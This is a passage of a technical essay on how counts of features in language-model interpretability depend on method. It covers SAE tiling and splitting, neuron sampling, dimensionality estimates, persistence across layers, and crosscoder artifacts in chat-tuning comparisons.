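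The reason is probably the fixed offset in the encoder. Suppose a latent should respond only to points within 15 degrees of its direction. At distance 1, it can do this by subtracting an offset of cos 15°, or about 0.97, from the inner product of its direction with the activation vector. At distance 0.5, the inner product is at most 0.5, so the latent does not respond even to points exactly in its direction. At distance 2, it responds to points up to 61 degrees away. Narrow tiles therefore work only if the feature has nearly the same strength whenever it is active.

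Real features vary in strength, including the weekday circle that Engels and colleagues studied. If most manifolds also vary in strength, the number of latents for a feature would depend on how many dimensions it spans and would depend little on dictionary width.

The exponents α and β are also uncertain. Michaud and colleagues measured β at roughly 0.05 on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, and on high-dimensional spheres the loss could keep falling up to at least 10,000 latents. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) reports a similar dependence on geometry across 150 synthetic manifolds. A manifold's dimension determined how fast dictionaries improved with width, and its curvature determined the error remaining at the largest width.

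To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they were active. Frequency declined with rank as a power law, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, and they inferred that α might be about 0.5 to 0.7. That inference seems to be a slip, because the exponent in their model is −(1+α). The measured exponents would then make α negative, and the number of features discovered would grow in proportion to the dictionary's width. Also, the frequencies of latents need not match those of features, since tiling itself would change how often latents are active.

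Their other rough estimates of α, 0.07 and 0.34, come from how quickly language models improve with size. With β = 0.05, these values imply that ten times as many latents would find about 9.6 and 6.1 times as many features, respectively. The distortion could therefore be slight even in the pathological regime.

A more direct test is to compare the latents' directions. If thousands of latents tiled a low-dimensional manifold, neighbouring ones would point almost the same way. In SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues saw no large group of such latents. Some of these SAEs had 10 to 100 latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97 (1 means the same direction). But in the one SAE they examined more closely, all those neighbours were dead, meaning they never activated in a test on more than 250 million tokens.

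This is good evidence against extremely fine tiling of a simple curve. It cannot rule out coarser tiling, because when eight latents are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring latents have a similarity of only 0.71.

### Ten latents for counting characters

A study of how a model decides when to start a new line gives a clear case of coarse tiling. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to track how many characters are already on the line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) looked for this count in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a crosscoder with 10 million latents.

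Ten latents responded to the position in the line. One was active when the line contained about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65, so two were usually active at once. The ranges became wider at higher counts, so equal stretches of the feature had different numbers of latents.

Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions contained 95 percent of their variance. The ten latents rebuilt this curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. When the researchers replaced the activation within the six dimensions with the average for a different count, the model changed its decision about the line break. This shows that the curve affects behaviour, which has not been shown for circles that researchers have seen only on a plot.

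Here a researcher could report one feature, six dimensions, ten latents or 150 values. Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. They say describing the model by its latents alone imposes a "complexity tax", because the description is true but needlessly complicated.

However, the number of latents did not grow rapidly with dictionary size. Gurnee and colleagues report that the same family appears in dictionaries of different sizes, although some of its latents split according to the width of the line. They also doubt that they would have found the curve without the latents. They had first tried fitting simple predictors to the activations, but this failed because they did not yet know which quantities to look for.

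### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a manifold in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. In capture, one small group of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold spans, reconstructs every point on the manifold. In shattering, different latents cover different parts of the manifold, with almost no overlap. In dilution, many latents with overlapping ranges are active together, and no small group is enough to reconstruct the manifold.

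A test of this distinction used artificial data with 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. Every SAE had 512 latents, but the number that could be active at once varied. Capture was best at about four active latents. The manifolds shattered with fewer and became diluted with more. The number of latents per manifold therefore depended on a training setting, even though the manifolds and the dictionary width stayed the same.

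Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For each of several concepts, such as years, colours and temperatures, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions each manifold spanned, which puts these SAEs in the dilution regime. For some shapes, a small part of the excess is unavoidable. Latent activations cannot be negative, so a circle around the origin needs at least three latents, though it spans only two dimensions.

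The latents for years show that tiles need not be neighbouring stretches of a curve. Most of the SAEs had latents for the last digit of the year, each active once every ten years, and other latents for the decade. In an idealised version, ten digit latents and ten decade latents could label a hundred years, and doubling the range to two hundred years would require only ten more decade latents.

These results also weaken the test based on neighbouring directions. Bhalla and colleagues found that latents on the same manifold often did not have similar directions, so a lack of near-duplicates does not show that a dictionary has one latent per feature. They identified groups more reliably by checking which latents were active together. Their account treats the weekdays as a manifold, which is disputed, but years and temperatures are more clearly continuous.

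### Two clusters and a thousand latents

An SAE can use many latents even when the data contain no curve. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) generated points in 100 dimensions from two round clusters whose centres were 4 apart. Each cluster had a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The obvious dictionary has two latents, one pointing towards each centre.

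They compared the best two-latent dictionary of this kind with an untrained dictionary of 1,000 latents. They drew the untrained dictionary's directions at random from the same distribution as the data and tuned only their common scale to each penalty weight. The random dictionary had a lower total loss at every penalty weight they tried up to about 7, a weight at which the two-latent dictionary responded to fewer than 2 percent of the points. More data would not reverse this result, because they did not fit the random dictionary to any particular sample. When they trained SAEs with many available latents on such data, the SAEs also used many of them.

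The extra latents reflect the scatter within the clusters rather than the number of clusters. The average squared length of a point is 104, of which only 5 lies along the line through the two centres. Two latents on that line can therefore account for at most about 5 percent of the total, while 1,000 latents can also describe some of the scatter in the other 99 directions.

In a real network, that scatter might contain other features that warrant their own latents. The example shows that using many latents can lower the loss even when there are only two clusters, but it does not show that extra latents in a language model are spurious.

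Makelov and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 small. They used sentences such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", which the model should complete with "Anna". The recipient's name can come either first or second, but the SAEs spread this two-valued property over ten or more latents. Each latent responded to a small set of sentences with no clear meaning in common, and the sets hardly overlapped. SAEs trained with different random seeds or on different sentences produced similar latents more often than chance would predict, so overfitting is probably not the whole explanation.

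### Strong features and high-variance directions

The same experiments provide some of the best evidence that strength affects a count. In GPT-2 small, one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) represents both the recipient's name and the giver's name. Removing either name had a similar effect on the model's answer. Across a wide range of settings, the SAEs often had a latent for nearly every one of the 216 names as a recipient, but never for more than 22 names as a giver. A dictionary of about 500 features would have been enough for both sets of names, and some of these SAEs had 8,192 latents.

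Makelov and colleagues noticed that the recipient features were slightly stronger than the giver features. When they weakened the recipient features in the activations, the SAEs found fewer recipients and more givers. Someone counting latents might have concluded that the head distinguishes far more recipients than givers, although it represents the same names in both roles.

The effect also appeared in synthetic data whose features differed only in strength. The difference shrank and eventually disappeared as the criterion for matching latents to names was loosened, so weak features may have been blurred together rather than missed.

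A dictionary can devote latents to variance that the network hardly uses. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun et al., 2024) compared two kinds of SAE for GPT-2 small. A local SAE learns only to reconstruct the activations at one layer. An end-to-end SAE with downstream reconstruction learns to preserve the model's final output and its activations in later layers.

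In a UMAP plot of the latents of both SAEs for layer 10, one region contained 593 latents from the local SAE and only 2 from the end-to-end SAE. These latents had no obvious theme in common, but they all pointed away from the direction in which the layer's activations vary most. Much of that variance comes from the first token of each text, which has an extremely large value in this direction.

At later positions, the value has little effect on the model's predictions. When Braun and colleagues replaced it with the value from an unrelated text, the predictions changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the next 29 principal components. (KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and is zero if they are identical.) The local SAE still preserved the direction accurately, because any reduction in squared error lowers its loss. The end-to-end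 SAE preserved it at the first position but mostly did not elsewhere.

The 593 local SAE latents come from a region that Braun and colleagues selected on a UMAP plot, where areas and gaps are unreliable. Some of these latents had clear meanings of their own, so we can't conclude that the SAE used all 593 for one feature. However, the end-to-end SAE had more latents than the local SAE in a layer 6 region for tokens that mark the start of a new text (48 compared with 2).

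In layer 6, the local and end-to-end SAEs both started with 46,080 latents and, when inserted into the model, worsened its predictions by about the same amount. About 26,000 latents remained in use in the local SAE and 15,000 in the end-to-end SAE. Changing only the training objective could therefore reduce the apparent number of features in the same network by over 40 percent. Raising the learning rate reduced the number of latents in use still further, with little loss of performance up to a point.

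### Splitting in wider dictionaries

When researchers train a wider dictionary on the same activations, several specific latents often replace one general latent, which is called feature splitting. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2024) gives an early example at scale, using dictionaries of three widths trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. A latent counted as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

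| Dictionary width | Dead latents | Live latents | Latents that replace one "San Francisco" latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million | 11 |

The number of San Francisco latents grew almost in proportion to the number of live latents, with about one per million in all three dictionaries. The model was the same each time. This is only one example, but it shows why a count of latents on a topic means little unless the size of the dictionary is also given.

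Wider dictionaries also had latents for concepts that the narrower ones lacked. The two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart among the nearby latents of the smallest. Even the largest had latents for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although the model could name all of them. The same dictionary can therefore have too many latents for San Francisco and too few for London.

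A concept's chance of having its own latent depended mainly on how often the concept occurred. The chance reached 50 percent when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents.

In the allocation model, the frequency of the rarest feature found falls as N^(−(1+α)) when discovery keeps pace with width, and as N^(−(1+β)) when tiling takes over. An inverse relation to N would fit a small α in the first case or a small β in the second, so it does not distinguish between the two cases.

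As Shi and colleagues describe, Leask and colleagues tried to distinguish new information from splitting by moving latents from a wider dictionary into a narrower one. Latents whose directions were unlike any in the narrower dictionary improved its reconstructions, and adding all of them reduced the squared error by about 10 percent. The wider dictionary therefore contained new information, but many of its other latents were variants of latents already in the narrower one.

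### Absorption and hedging

Other errors, such as absorption, do not inflate the count. In absorption, a general latent fails to activate where a more specific one is active. Suppose one feature means "begins with S" and another means "is the word *short*". If each has its own latent, both latents are active on the word "short", and their activations sum to 2. The SAE can instead add the "begins with S" direction to the direction of the "short" latent, which then reconstructs the same activation alone, and the sum falls to 1.

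Chanin and colleagues found a case like this in Gemma 2 2B. According to Shi and colleagues, a latent that responded to most words beginning with S did not activate on "short", and a latent for "short" supplied the first-letter information instead. The total number of latents is still correct in such a case, but the general feature looks rarer than it is.

Hedging makes the count too low. If a dictionary has fewer latents than the network has features, it can reduce its reconstruction error by merging features that tend to occur together into one latent. Shi and colleagues point out that this merging is a mistake only if the network itself represents the features separately. Hedging is worst in narrow dictionaries and splitting increases with width, so changing the width reduces one problem but worsens the other.

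### Where the comparison with tissue fails

The profile-count formula assumes random cuts, but optimisation determines where the latents go. A pathologist who knows the mean height of the cells can correct a count of profiles by dividing by it. No single number corrects a count of latents in this way, because the number of latents on a feature depends on the feature's frequency, strength and geometry, on the penalty, and on the other features in the data.

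If one type of cell grows without the tissue swelling, the other types leave as many profiles as before. In a dictionary of fixed width, however, features compete for latents, so a feature that becomes stronger or more common can take latents from others. Some features may then seem to disappear even though the network still represents them, just as the French cluster disappeared from the PCA plot when the chemistry feature became stronger.

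Splitting may also reveal real features. Two latents that replace a general one may correspond to a distinction the network makes, whereas two profiles of one cell are never two cells. The local SAE of Braun and colleagues had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "posted by". In the end-to-end SAE, individual latents responded to "by" or "from" in a much broader range of contexts. This suggests that the finer distinctions contribute little to the model's predictions, at least on average. But "stop by" and "led by" mean different things, and a distinction that rarely affects the output could still matter when it does.

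To test whether split latents affect a model's behaviour differently, researchers would have to change each one separately and compare the results. Shi and colleagues looked for such a test of the ten or more latents that encode the order of names in GPT-2 small, but did not find one.

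## Counts from sampled neurons, single layers and fine-tuned models

Researchers can also look for features without a learned dictionary by examining neurons one at a time. Working out what activates a neuron takes effort, so they may examine only some of the neurons in a layer. The number of features they find then depends on how many neurons carry each feature.

### Finding a feature in a sample of neurons

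Suppose a layer has n neurons and s of them carry a certain feature. A researcher examines k neurons at random and counts the feature as found if at least one of the k carries it. If the sample is a small part of the layer, the chance of finding the feature is about

P = 1 − (1 − s/n)^k

because each examined neuron has a chance of 1 − s/n of not carrying it. The table applies this formula to a layer with 10,000 neurons and 1,000 features, of which the researcher examines 100 neurons.

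| Neurons carrying each feature | Chance of finding a given feature | Features found | Neuron responses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 9.5% | 95 | 100 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 634 | 1,000 |

A researcher who compared the last two layers would count almost seven times as many features in one as in the other, although each contains 1,000.

When ks/n is small, P is close to ks/n. The expected number of features found is then the true number times the mean spread times k/n, which has the same form as the profile-count formula, with spread in place of cell height. At larger spreads the count grows more slowly, because the researcher finds the same feature on several neurons but counts it once. In the last column, each response counts separately, so the total stays proportional to the spread.

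The bias shrinks as the sample grows. If a researcher examines half of the layer, the chance of missing a feature carried by 10 neurons is only about 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,000. Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network, so this error is easier to avoid there than in a brain.

The formula also assumes that the researcher notices every response, however weak. If a feature's direction has length 1 and is spread evenly over s neurons, its weight on each neuron is 1/√s, which is 0.32 for 10 neurons and 0.10 for 100. A researcher who ignores weights below 0.2 would still find 95 of the 1,000 features in the second layer of the table, but none in the third. Greater spread can therefore raise or lower the count, depending on the threshold, whereas a taller cell is always more likely to meet a random section.

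### The same features on different axes

A feature's spread depends on the choice of axes as well as on the feature. In the earlier 45-degree example, a rotation spreads each of two features over two neurons, although the features remain at right angles.

Suppose each of the 1,000 features in the layer of 10,000 neurons starts on its own neuron. A researcher who samples 100 neurons then finds about 10 features. Rotating the axes in pairs by 45 degrees spreads each feature over two neurons, and the researcher finds about 20. Each further round with new pairs doubles the number of neurons that carry each feature. After seven rounds that number is 128, and the researcher finds about 724 features if they notice every response. The rotations don't change the angles between the features or the information in the layer.

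Whether this matters depends on the part of the network. In the running activation vector that most language models pass from layer to layer, the axes are essentially arbitrary, so we can learn little about the model from a feature's spread over them. Where the architecture gives the axes a special role, spread is a real property of the network, but a count that rises with spread still doesn't measure the number of features.

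Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the inner products between feature directions rather than by the responses of neurons. Rotating the axes doesn't change these inner products, but computing them requires estimates of the feature directions.

### Dimensionality grows with the number of neurons recorded

Neuroscientists have studied the effect of sampling neurons more closely, because they can usually record only a small share of a brain's neurons. Instead of counting features, they often estimate how many dimensions the activity occupies. A common measure is the participation ratio,

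D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components. If 50 components have equal variance and the rest have none, D is 50. Components with little variance add little to it.

The participation ratio D does not depend on the choice of axes if every neuron is included, but it does depend on how strong the features are. In the earlier PCA plot example, the code, French and chemistry features had variances of 4.00, 1.44 and 0.99, which give a D of 2.17. Raising the chemistry feature's strength from 10 to 13 increases D to 2.42, although there are still three features. Strengthening the code feature instead would lower D.

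Sampling adds a further error. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, showed that, under simplifying assumptions, the measured value follows

1/D_measured ≈ 1/(number of inputs) + 1/(number of neurons) + 1/D_true

If the true dimensionality is 50, a recording of 100 neurons with 200 inputs gives an estimate of about 29. Unlimited inputs with the same 100 neurons would raise the estimate only to 33.

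The error arises because the usual formula averages products of activations, and some of these products contain the same neuron or the same input twice. Chun and colleagues leave those products out. In tests on artificial data with 50 true dimensions, their estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. On four sets of brain recordings from mice, macaques and humans, it changed far less with sample size than the usual estimate, although nobody knows the true value for those recordings.

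Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, examined recordings from the visual cortex of mice, with an average of 319 neurons per session. They write the participation ratio for N neurons as

D = N / (1 + v² + (N − 1)c)

where v measures how unequal the neurons' variances are and c is the mean squared covariance between two neurons, relative to the square of their average variance. With illustrative values of v² = 1 and c = 0.01, D is 33 for 100 neurons, 83 for 1,000 and 98 for 10,000, and it can never exceed 100. For small samples the term with c hardly matters, so D grows almost in proportion to N. This may be why Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, found linear growth in small groups of neurons from rats.

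This formula implies that the dimensionality in the mouse visual cortex levels off by a few thousand neurons. Dahmen and colleagues tested the extrapolation on another data set, with recordings of more than 10,000 neurons from the frontal cortex. Predictions from random samples of 275 neurons agreed well with the values for the larger groups. Wang, Mai and colleagues, in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, also found that the participation ratio approaches a maximum in zebrafish.

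Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict this in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*. They imaged one million neurons across the mouse cortex and found that dimensionality kept growing with the number of neurons. Sixteen dimensions related to behaviour held half of the variance, while the growth came from dimensions with no immediate link to behaviour. Alipasha Vaziri, who worked on the study, suggests in Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* that earlier views of the brain's dimensionality may have resulted from recording too few neurons.

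Both results could be correct if they count different things. Suppose sixteen dimensions share half of the variance equally and 1,000 others share the rest equally. The participation ratio is then 63. Spreading the second half over 100,000 dimensions instead raises the ratio only to 64, but it raises a count of every reliably measurable dimension almost a hundredfold.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) uses a count of this second kind, the number of principal components that can be measured reliably. In recordings from worms, zebrafish and mice, the count tended to grow as a power law in the number of neurons measured. Extrapolations to the whole mouse brain ranged from about 10,000 to 1 million dimensions. When the count grows this way, recording more neurons raises it even in the same animal.

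Williamson, Cowley and colleagues (2016) found in *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* that tens of neurons can be enough to identify the dominant patterns of shared activity. A small sample misses the weak patterns.

How the neurons are chosen also matters. The theory of Wang and colleagues predicts different growth for random samples, recordings of one brain region, and groups chosen by their activity. Someone who examines only the neurons of a language model that respond most strongly to chemistry has chosen them by activity, so the formula for random samples does not apply.

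### Features that persist across layers

In most language models, each layer adds its output to the running activation vector. A feature added by one layer can therefore remain readable many layers later, until another layer cancels or overwrites it. A dictionary trained on one layer may find both features that the layer has just added and features from earlier layers.

Suppose a model has M layers, B features appear in it, and each is present in ℓ̄ layers on average. Adding up the features present in every layer counts each feature once for every layer it lasts, which gives B × ℓ̄. The average number present in one layer is therefore

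features present per layer = (B/M) × ℓ̄

The average number of features in a layer equals the number of new features per layer times their mean persistence, so persistence corresponds to cell height in stereology. The identity is exact, but it assumes we can tell when a feature is present and when two layers contain the same feature.

Suppose a model has 48 layers and 24,000 features that each last 8 layers. Then 500 new features appear per layer, and an average layer contains 4,000. If fine-tuning made the same features last 12 layers, an average layer would contain 6,000, even though the model had learned no new features. Adding up the counts from separate dictionaries for all 48 layers would be worse still, because it would count each feature 8 or 12 times.

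A single layer also over-represents features that last for many layers. If half of the features last 2 layers and half last 14, the long-lived ones make up seven eighths of those in an average layer.

Chun and colleagues measured the dimensionality of each layer in a Llama 3 language model. They used translations of the same 483 sentences in nine languages and took the activation vector at each sentence's last token. Dimensionality rose towards the middle layers and then fell. The middle layers could contain more features, or the same features could have more equal variances there. If there are more features, some may have persisted from earlier layers.

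The researchers had access to all 4,096 neurons, so sampling error came only from the sentences. With a tenth of the sentences, or about 48 per language, the usual estimate of dimensionality could not exceed 48, however many dimensions the activity had. The estimate was far too low, but it preserved the overall rise and fall across layers.

To measure persistence, a researcher has to decide when activity in two layers belongs to the same feature. In a crosscoder trained on several layers, a latent's persistence is the number of layers for which its decoder vector is not close to zero. A single SAE trained on vectors from all the layers has only one direction per latent, so a feature whose direction gradually changes across layers would look like a series of short-lived latents. Researchers can also train a separate SAE for each layer and match latents with similar directions or activations,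 but the result depends on the similarity threshold.

Persistence measured in these ways can depend on a latent's strength. Suppose the lengths of a latent's directions in eight successive layers are 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the latent counts as present in three layers. Doubling every length would raise the count to five, even if no layer had started or stopped using the feature.

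### Counting each feature at its first layer

The disector avoids the effect of height by counting each cell only where it ends. The corresponding rule for layers is to count a latent only if it has no match in the previous layer. Each feature then adds one to the total, however many layers it lasts. In the example, the count would be 500 per layer whether features lasted 8 or 12 layers.

The rule is sensitive to missed matches. Suppose a researcher fails to match a persisting feature to the previous layer with probability e, and so counts it as new. The expected count becomes

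apparent new features per layer = true new features per layer × (1 + e × (ℓ̄ − 1))

If features last 8 layers, 3,500 of the 4,000 in an average layer were already present in the layer before. If the researcher misses 10 percent of those matches, 350 old features look new, and the count is 850 instead of 500. If features last 12 layers, the count rises to 1,050, although the correct count is still 500. The count therefore depends again on how long features last, and the rule was meant to remove that dependence.

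Learned dictionaries can easily cause such misses. If the dictionary for one layer has a single latent for San Francisco and the dictionary for the next layer has three, a strict one-to-one match leaves two apparent new features. Matching can also make the count too low, by pairing a new feature with an old one that has a similar direction.

Gradual strengthening distorts the count less. A feature that strengthens slowly crosses the threshold once, so the researcher still counts it once, though perhaps several layers late. If it never crosses the threshold, the researcher misses it, and fine-tuning that strengthens it past the threshold would make it look new. The researcher would count a feature twice if it disappeared and returned, like a branching cell that leaves one section and reappears in the next.

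Gradual rotation creates a deeper problem, because the count then depends on which layers are compared. If a feature's direction turns by 15 degrees from each layer to the next, neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.97, and almost any rule would match them. By the seventh layer, the direction is at right angles to where it began. Matching neighbouring layers gives one feature, while comparing the first layer directly with the seventh gives two.

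Counting features is similarly ambiguous in the month questions that Feucht and colleagues studied. The model represents the sum 14 at layer 18 and later converts it to February. February could count as a new feature or as the old one in a different form, and improving the matching algorithm would not resolve this.

### How a crosscoder labels latents as new

Fine-tuning trains a base model further, for instance to turn it into a chatbot, and researchers want to know which features this adds. Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, seem to offer a simple way to find out. A researcher trains one dictionary on both models and looks for latents needed only for the fine-tuned model.

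Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined whether such latents are really specific to the fine-tuned model in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. Their main experiment compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at a middle layer, using a dictionary of 73,728 latents.

For each input, latent j has one activation f_j, which the two models share. It also has two directions, d_base and d_chat, which the crosscoder uses to rebuild the activation vector of each model. An L1-trained crosscoder reduces the reconstruction errors of both models plus a penalty proportional to

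f_j × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

summed over all latents. To see which model uses a latent, Minder and colleagues compare the lengths of its directions:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

A latent whose base and chat directions are equally long has Δ = 0.5. A latent counts as "chat-only" if Δ is at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most one fifth as long as its chat direction. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, 1,437 base-only latents and 53,569 shared ones.

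A short base direction shows only that the crosscoder does not use this latent to rebuild the base model's activations. The base model may still represent the concept, so the first figure may overcount the concepts that chat training added.

### Complete shrinkage

In complete shrinkage, a feature is weaker in the base model than in the chat model, and the penalty reduces its base direction to zero. The feature then remains in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder does not reconstruct.

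A simplified calculation, which is not from the paper, shows how this happens. Let a feature have strength 1 in the chat model and strength a in the base model, and let the latent contribute an amount b to the base reconstruction. If the reconstruction loss is half the squared error and the penalty has weight μ, the part of the loss that depends on b is

½(a − b)² + μb

The best value is b = a − μ, or zero if a is smaller than μ. With μ = 0.2, a feature with a base strength of 0.2 or less disappears from the base reconstruction. The chat contribution falls from 1 to 0.8, so the latent counts as chat-only if b is at most 0.16, which means a base strength of at most 0.36.

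Now suppose a feature has strength 0.3 in both models. The crosscoder gives it two equally long directions and labels it as shared. If fine-tuning had instead raised its strength to 1 in the chat model, the contributions would be 0.1 and 0.8, and the feature would count as chat-only even though fine-tuning had only strengthened a feature the base model already had.

This is the closest parallel to a pathologist who mistakes enlarged cells for extra cells, but the error comes from a threshold rather than the chance of a random cut. Once the feature is strong enough to be labelled chat-only, strengthening it further doesn't raise the count, whereas a cell that keeps growing keeps adding profiles. A better comparison may be with cells that were too small to see on the first slide.

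### Latent decoupling

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses two latents for one concept. Suppose both models represent the concept in the same way, with directions of length 1 and an activation of 2. A single shared latent has a penalty proportional to 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The crosscoder could instead use one latent with only a chat direction and another with only a base direction. The reconstructions would be identical, and each latent's penalty would be proportional to 2, for the same total of 4. The L1 loss therefore doesn't favor one shared latent over two exclusive ones.

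The same can happen when the models use a concept on different but overlapping sets of inputs. The clearest description would have three latents, one for the overlap and one for the inputs specific to each model. But the crosscoder can reach the same loss with only two, a chat latent and a base latent that are both active on the overlap. The chat latent is then specific to the chat model on only some of its inputs.

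Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60 percent of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts. Some of these pairs may show a real change, in which the chat model uses an old concept in new contexts, but that would not be an additional feature.

### Testing the chat-only latents

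To check whether a latent's concept is present in the base model after all, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. They take the chat direction of the latent and look for the multiple β that best explains the base model's activations:

β_base = the value of β that minimises Σ ‖β f_j d_chat − h_base‖²

where the sum runs over inputs and h_base is the base model's activation vector. They do the same for the chat model and divide the two results. If latents and concepts are simply on or off, β equals the concept's strength times the chance that it is present when the latent is active. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

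They then calculate the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstructions of the activations and for its reconstruction errors. A high ratio in the errors points to complete shrinkage, because the crosscoder has left the concept out of the base model's reconstruction. A high ratio in the reconstructions points to latent decoupling, because other latents have already supplied the concept.

Both problems occurred in the L1 crosscoder. The reconstruction ratios of many chat-only latents overlapped with those of shared latents, and the error ratios reached about 0.5. Latents that were active more often tended to have higher error ratios (rank correlation 0.83), so they were at greater risk of being mislabelled.

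Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on other pairs of models. The table shows how many latents each crosscoder labelled as exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and how many of those labels were false because the ratio was above 0.6. BatchTopK is an alternative training method.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: labelled exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
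| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

The last row compares a model that could already reason with a version given much more reinforcement learning on reasoning. Someone relying on the L1 crosscoder could have reported 59 new reasoning features, but only one of them passed the test.

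Some of the evidence suggests that these false labels come mainly from decoupling rather than from the strengthening of weak features. For the medical model, Minder and colleagues report high reconstruction ratios. In the Gemma chat comparison, the error ratios reached only about 0.5, below the threshold of 0.6. For the reasoning model, they do not say how many of the 58 false labels came from shrinkage and how many from decoupling, so the 98.3 percent figure can't be taken as the rate at which enlarged features are mistaken for new ones.

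The test can also misclassify a feature that fine-tuning only strengthened as exclusive to the chat model. If a concept has strength 0.25 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, and both models use it on the same inputs, the overall ratio is 0.25. This falls below a threshold of 0.6, so the concept would count as exclusive to the chat model, although fine-tuning only quadrupled its strength. In their main analysis, Minder and colleagues use a stricter standard, which requires an error ratio below 0.2 and a reconstruction ratio below 0.5. Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents did not meet it.

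### Removing the penalty on length

BatchTopK training keeps a fixed number of the strongest latent activations in each batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero. It does not penalize the length of the directions, so a weak base direction can remain if it improves the reconstruction, which reduces complete shrinkage. Decoupling becomes wasteful, because two exclusive latents use two of the kept activations where a shared latent would use one.

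In the Gemma chat comparison, changing the training method while keeping the same models, layer and dictionary width reduced the number of chat-only latents from 3,176 to 134 and the number of base-only latents from 1,437 to 5. The apparent number of new concepts therefore fell by a factor of about 24.

The lower number may be wrong, because BatchTopK favours shared latents. In a small example from the paper, a latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2 and is chosen over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model only. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this preference by choosing the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but it also increased decoupling and did not increase the number of latents that passed their test.

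The zeros for medical and reasoning training are also hard to interpret, because a method that labels no latents as exclusive has no false positives but may have missed real changes. In the reasoning comparison, Latent Scaling found 22 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder with ratios below 0.6, though none below 0.2.

In the Gemma chat comparison, the count of chat-specific latents also depends strongly on the threshold, which sets how much of a trace in the base model one is willing to ignore. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 301 latents with ratios below 0.2, 979 below 0.4 and 2,035 below 0.6. The L1 crosscoder had 13, 201 and 982 at the same thresholds, so BatchTopK isolates chat-specific latents better at each of them.

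### What the remaining latents do

To test whether the chat-specific latents matter for behaviour, Minder and colleagues added the latents' contributions to the base model's activations and passed the sum through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and those of the unmodified chat model.

The researchers took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ and split them in half by Δ. Near the start of a response, the half with the higher Δ reduced the divergence by 50 percent and the other half by 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with a high Δ did no better than those with a lower Δ. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The L1 crosscoder had therefore also captured important differences between the models, but Δ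 did not identify them.

Neither dictionary captured the whole difference. Using all the latents reduced the divergence by 59 percent over full responses. Keeping the base reconstruction and adding only the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder did not reconstruct reduced it slightly more. A list of chat-specific latents is therefore incomplete even if every entry is correct.

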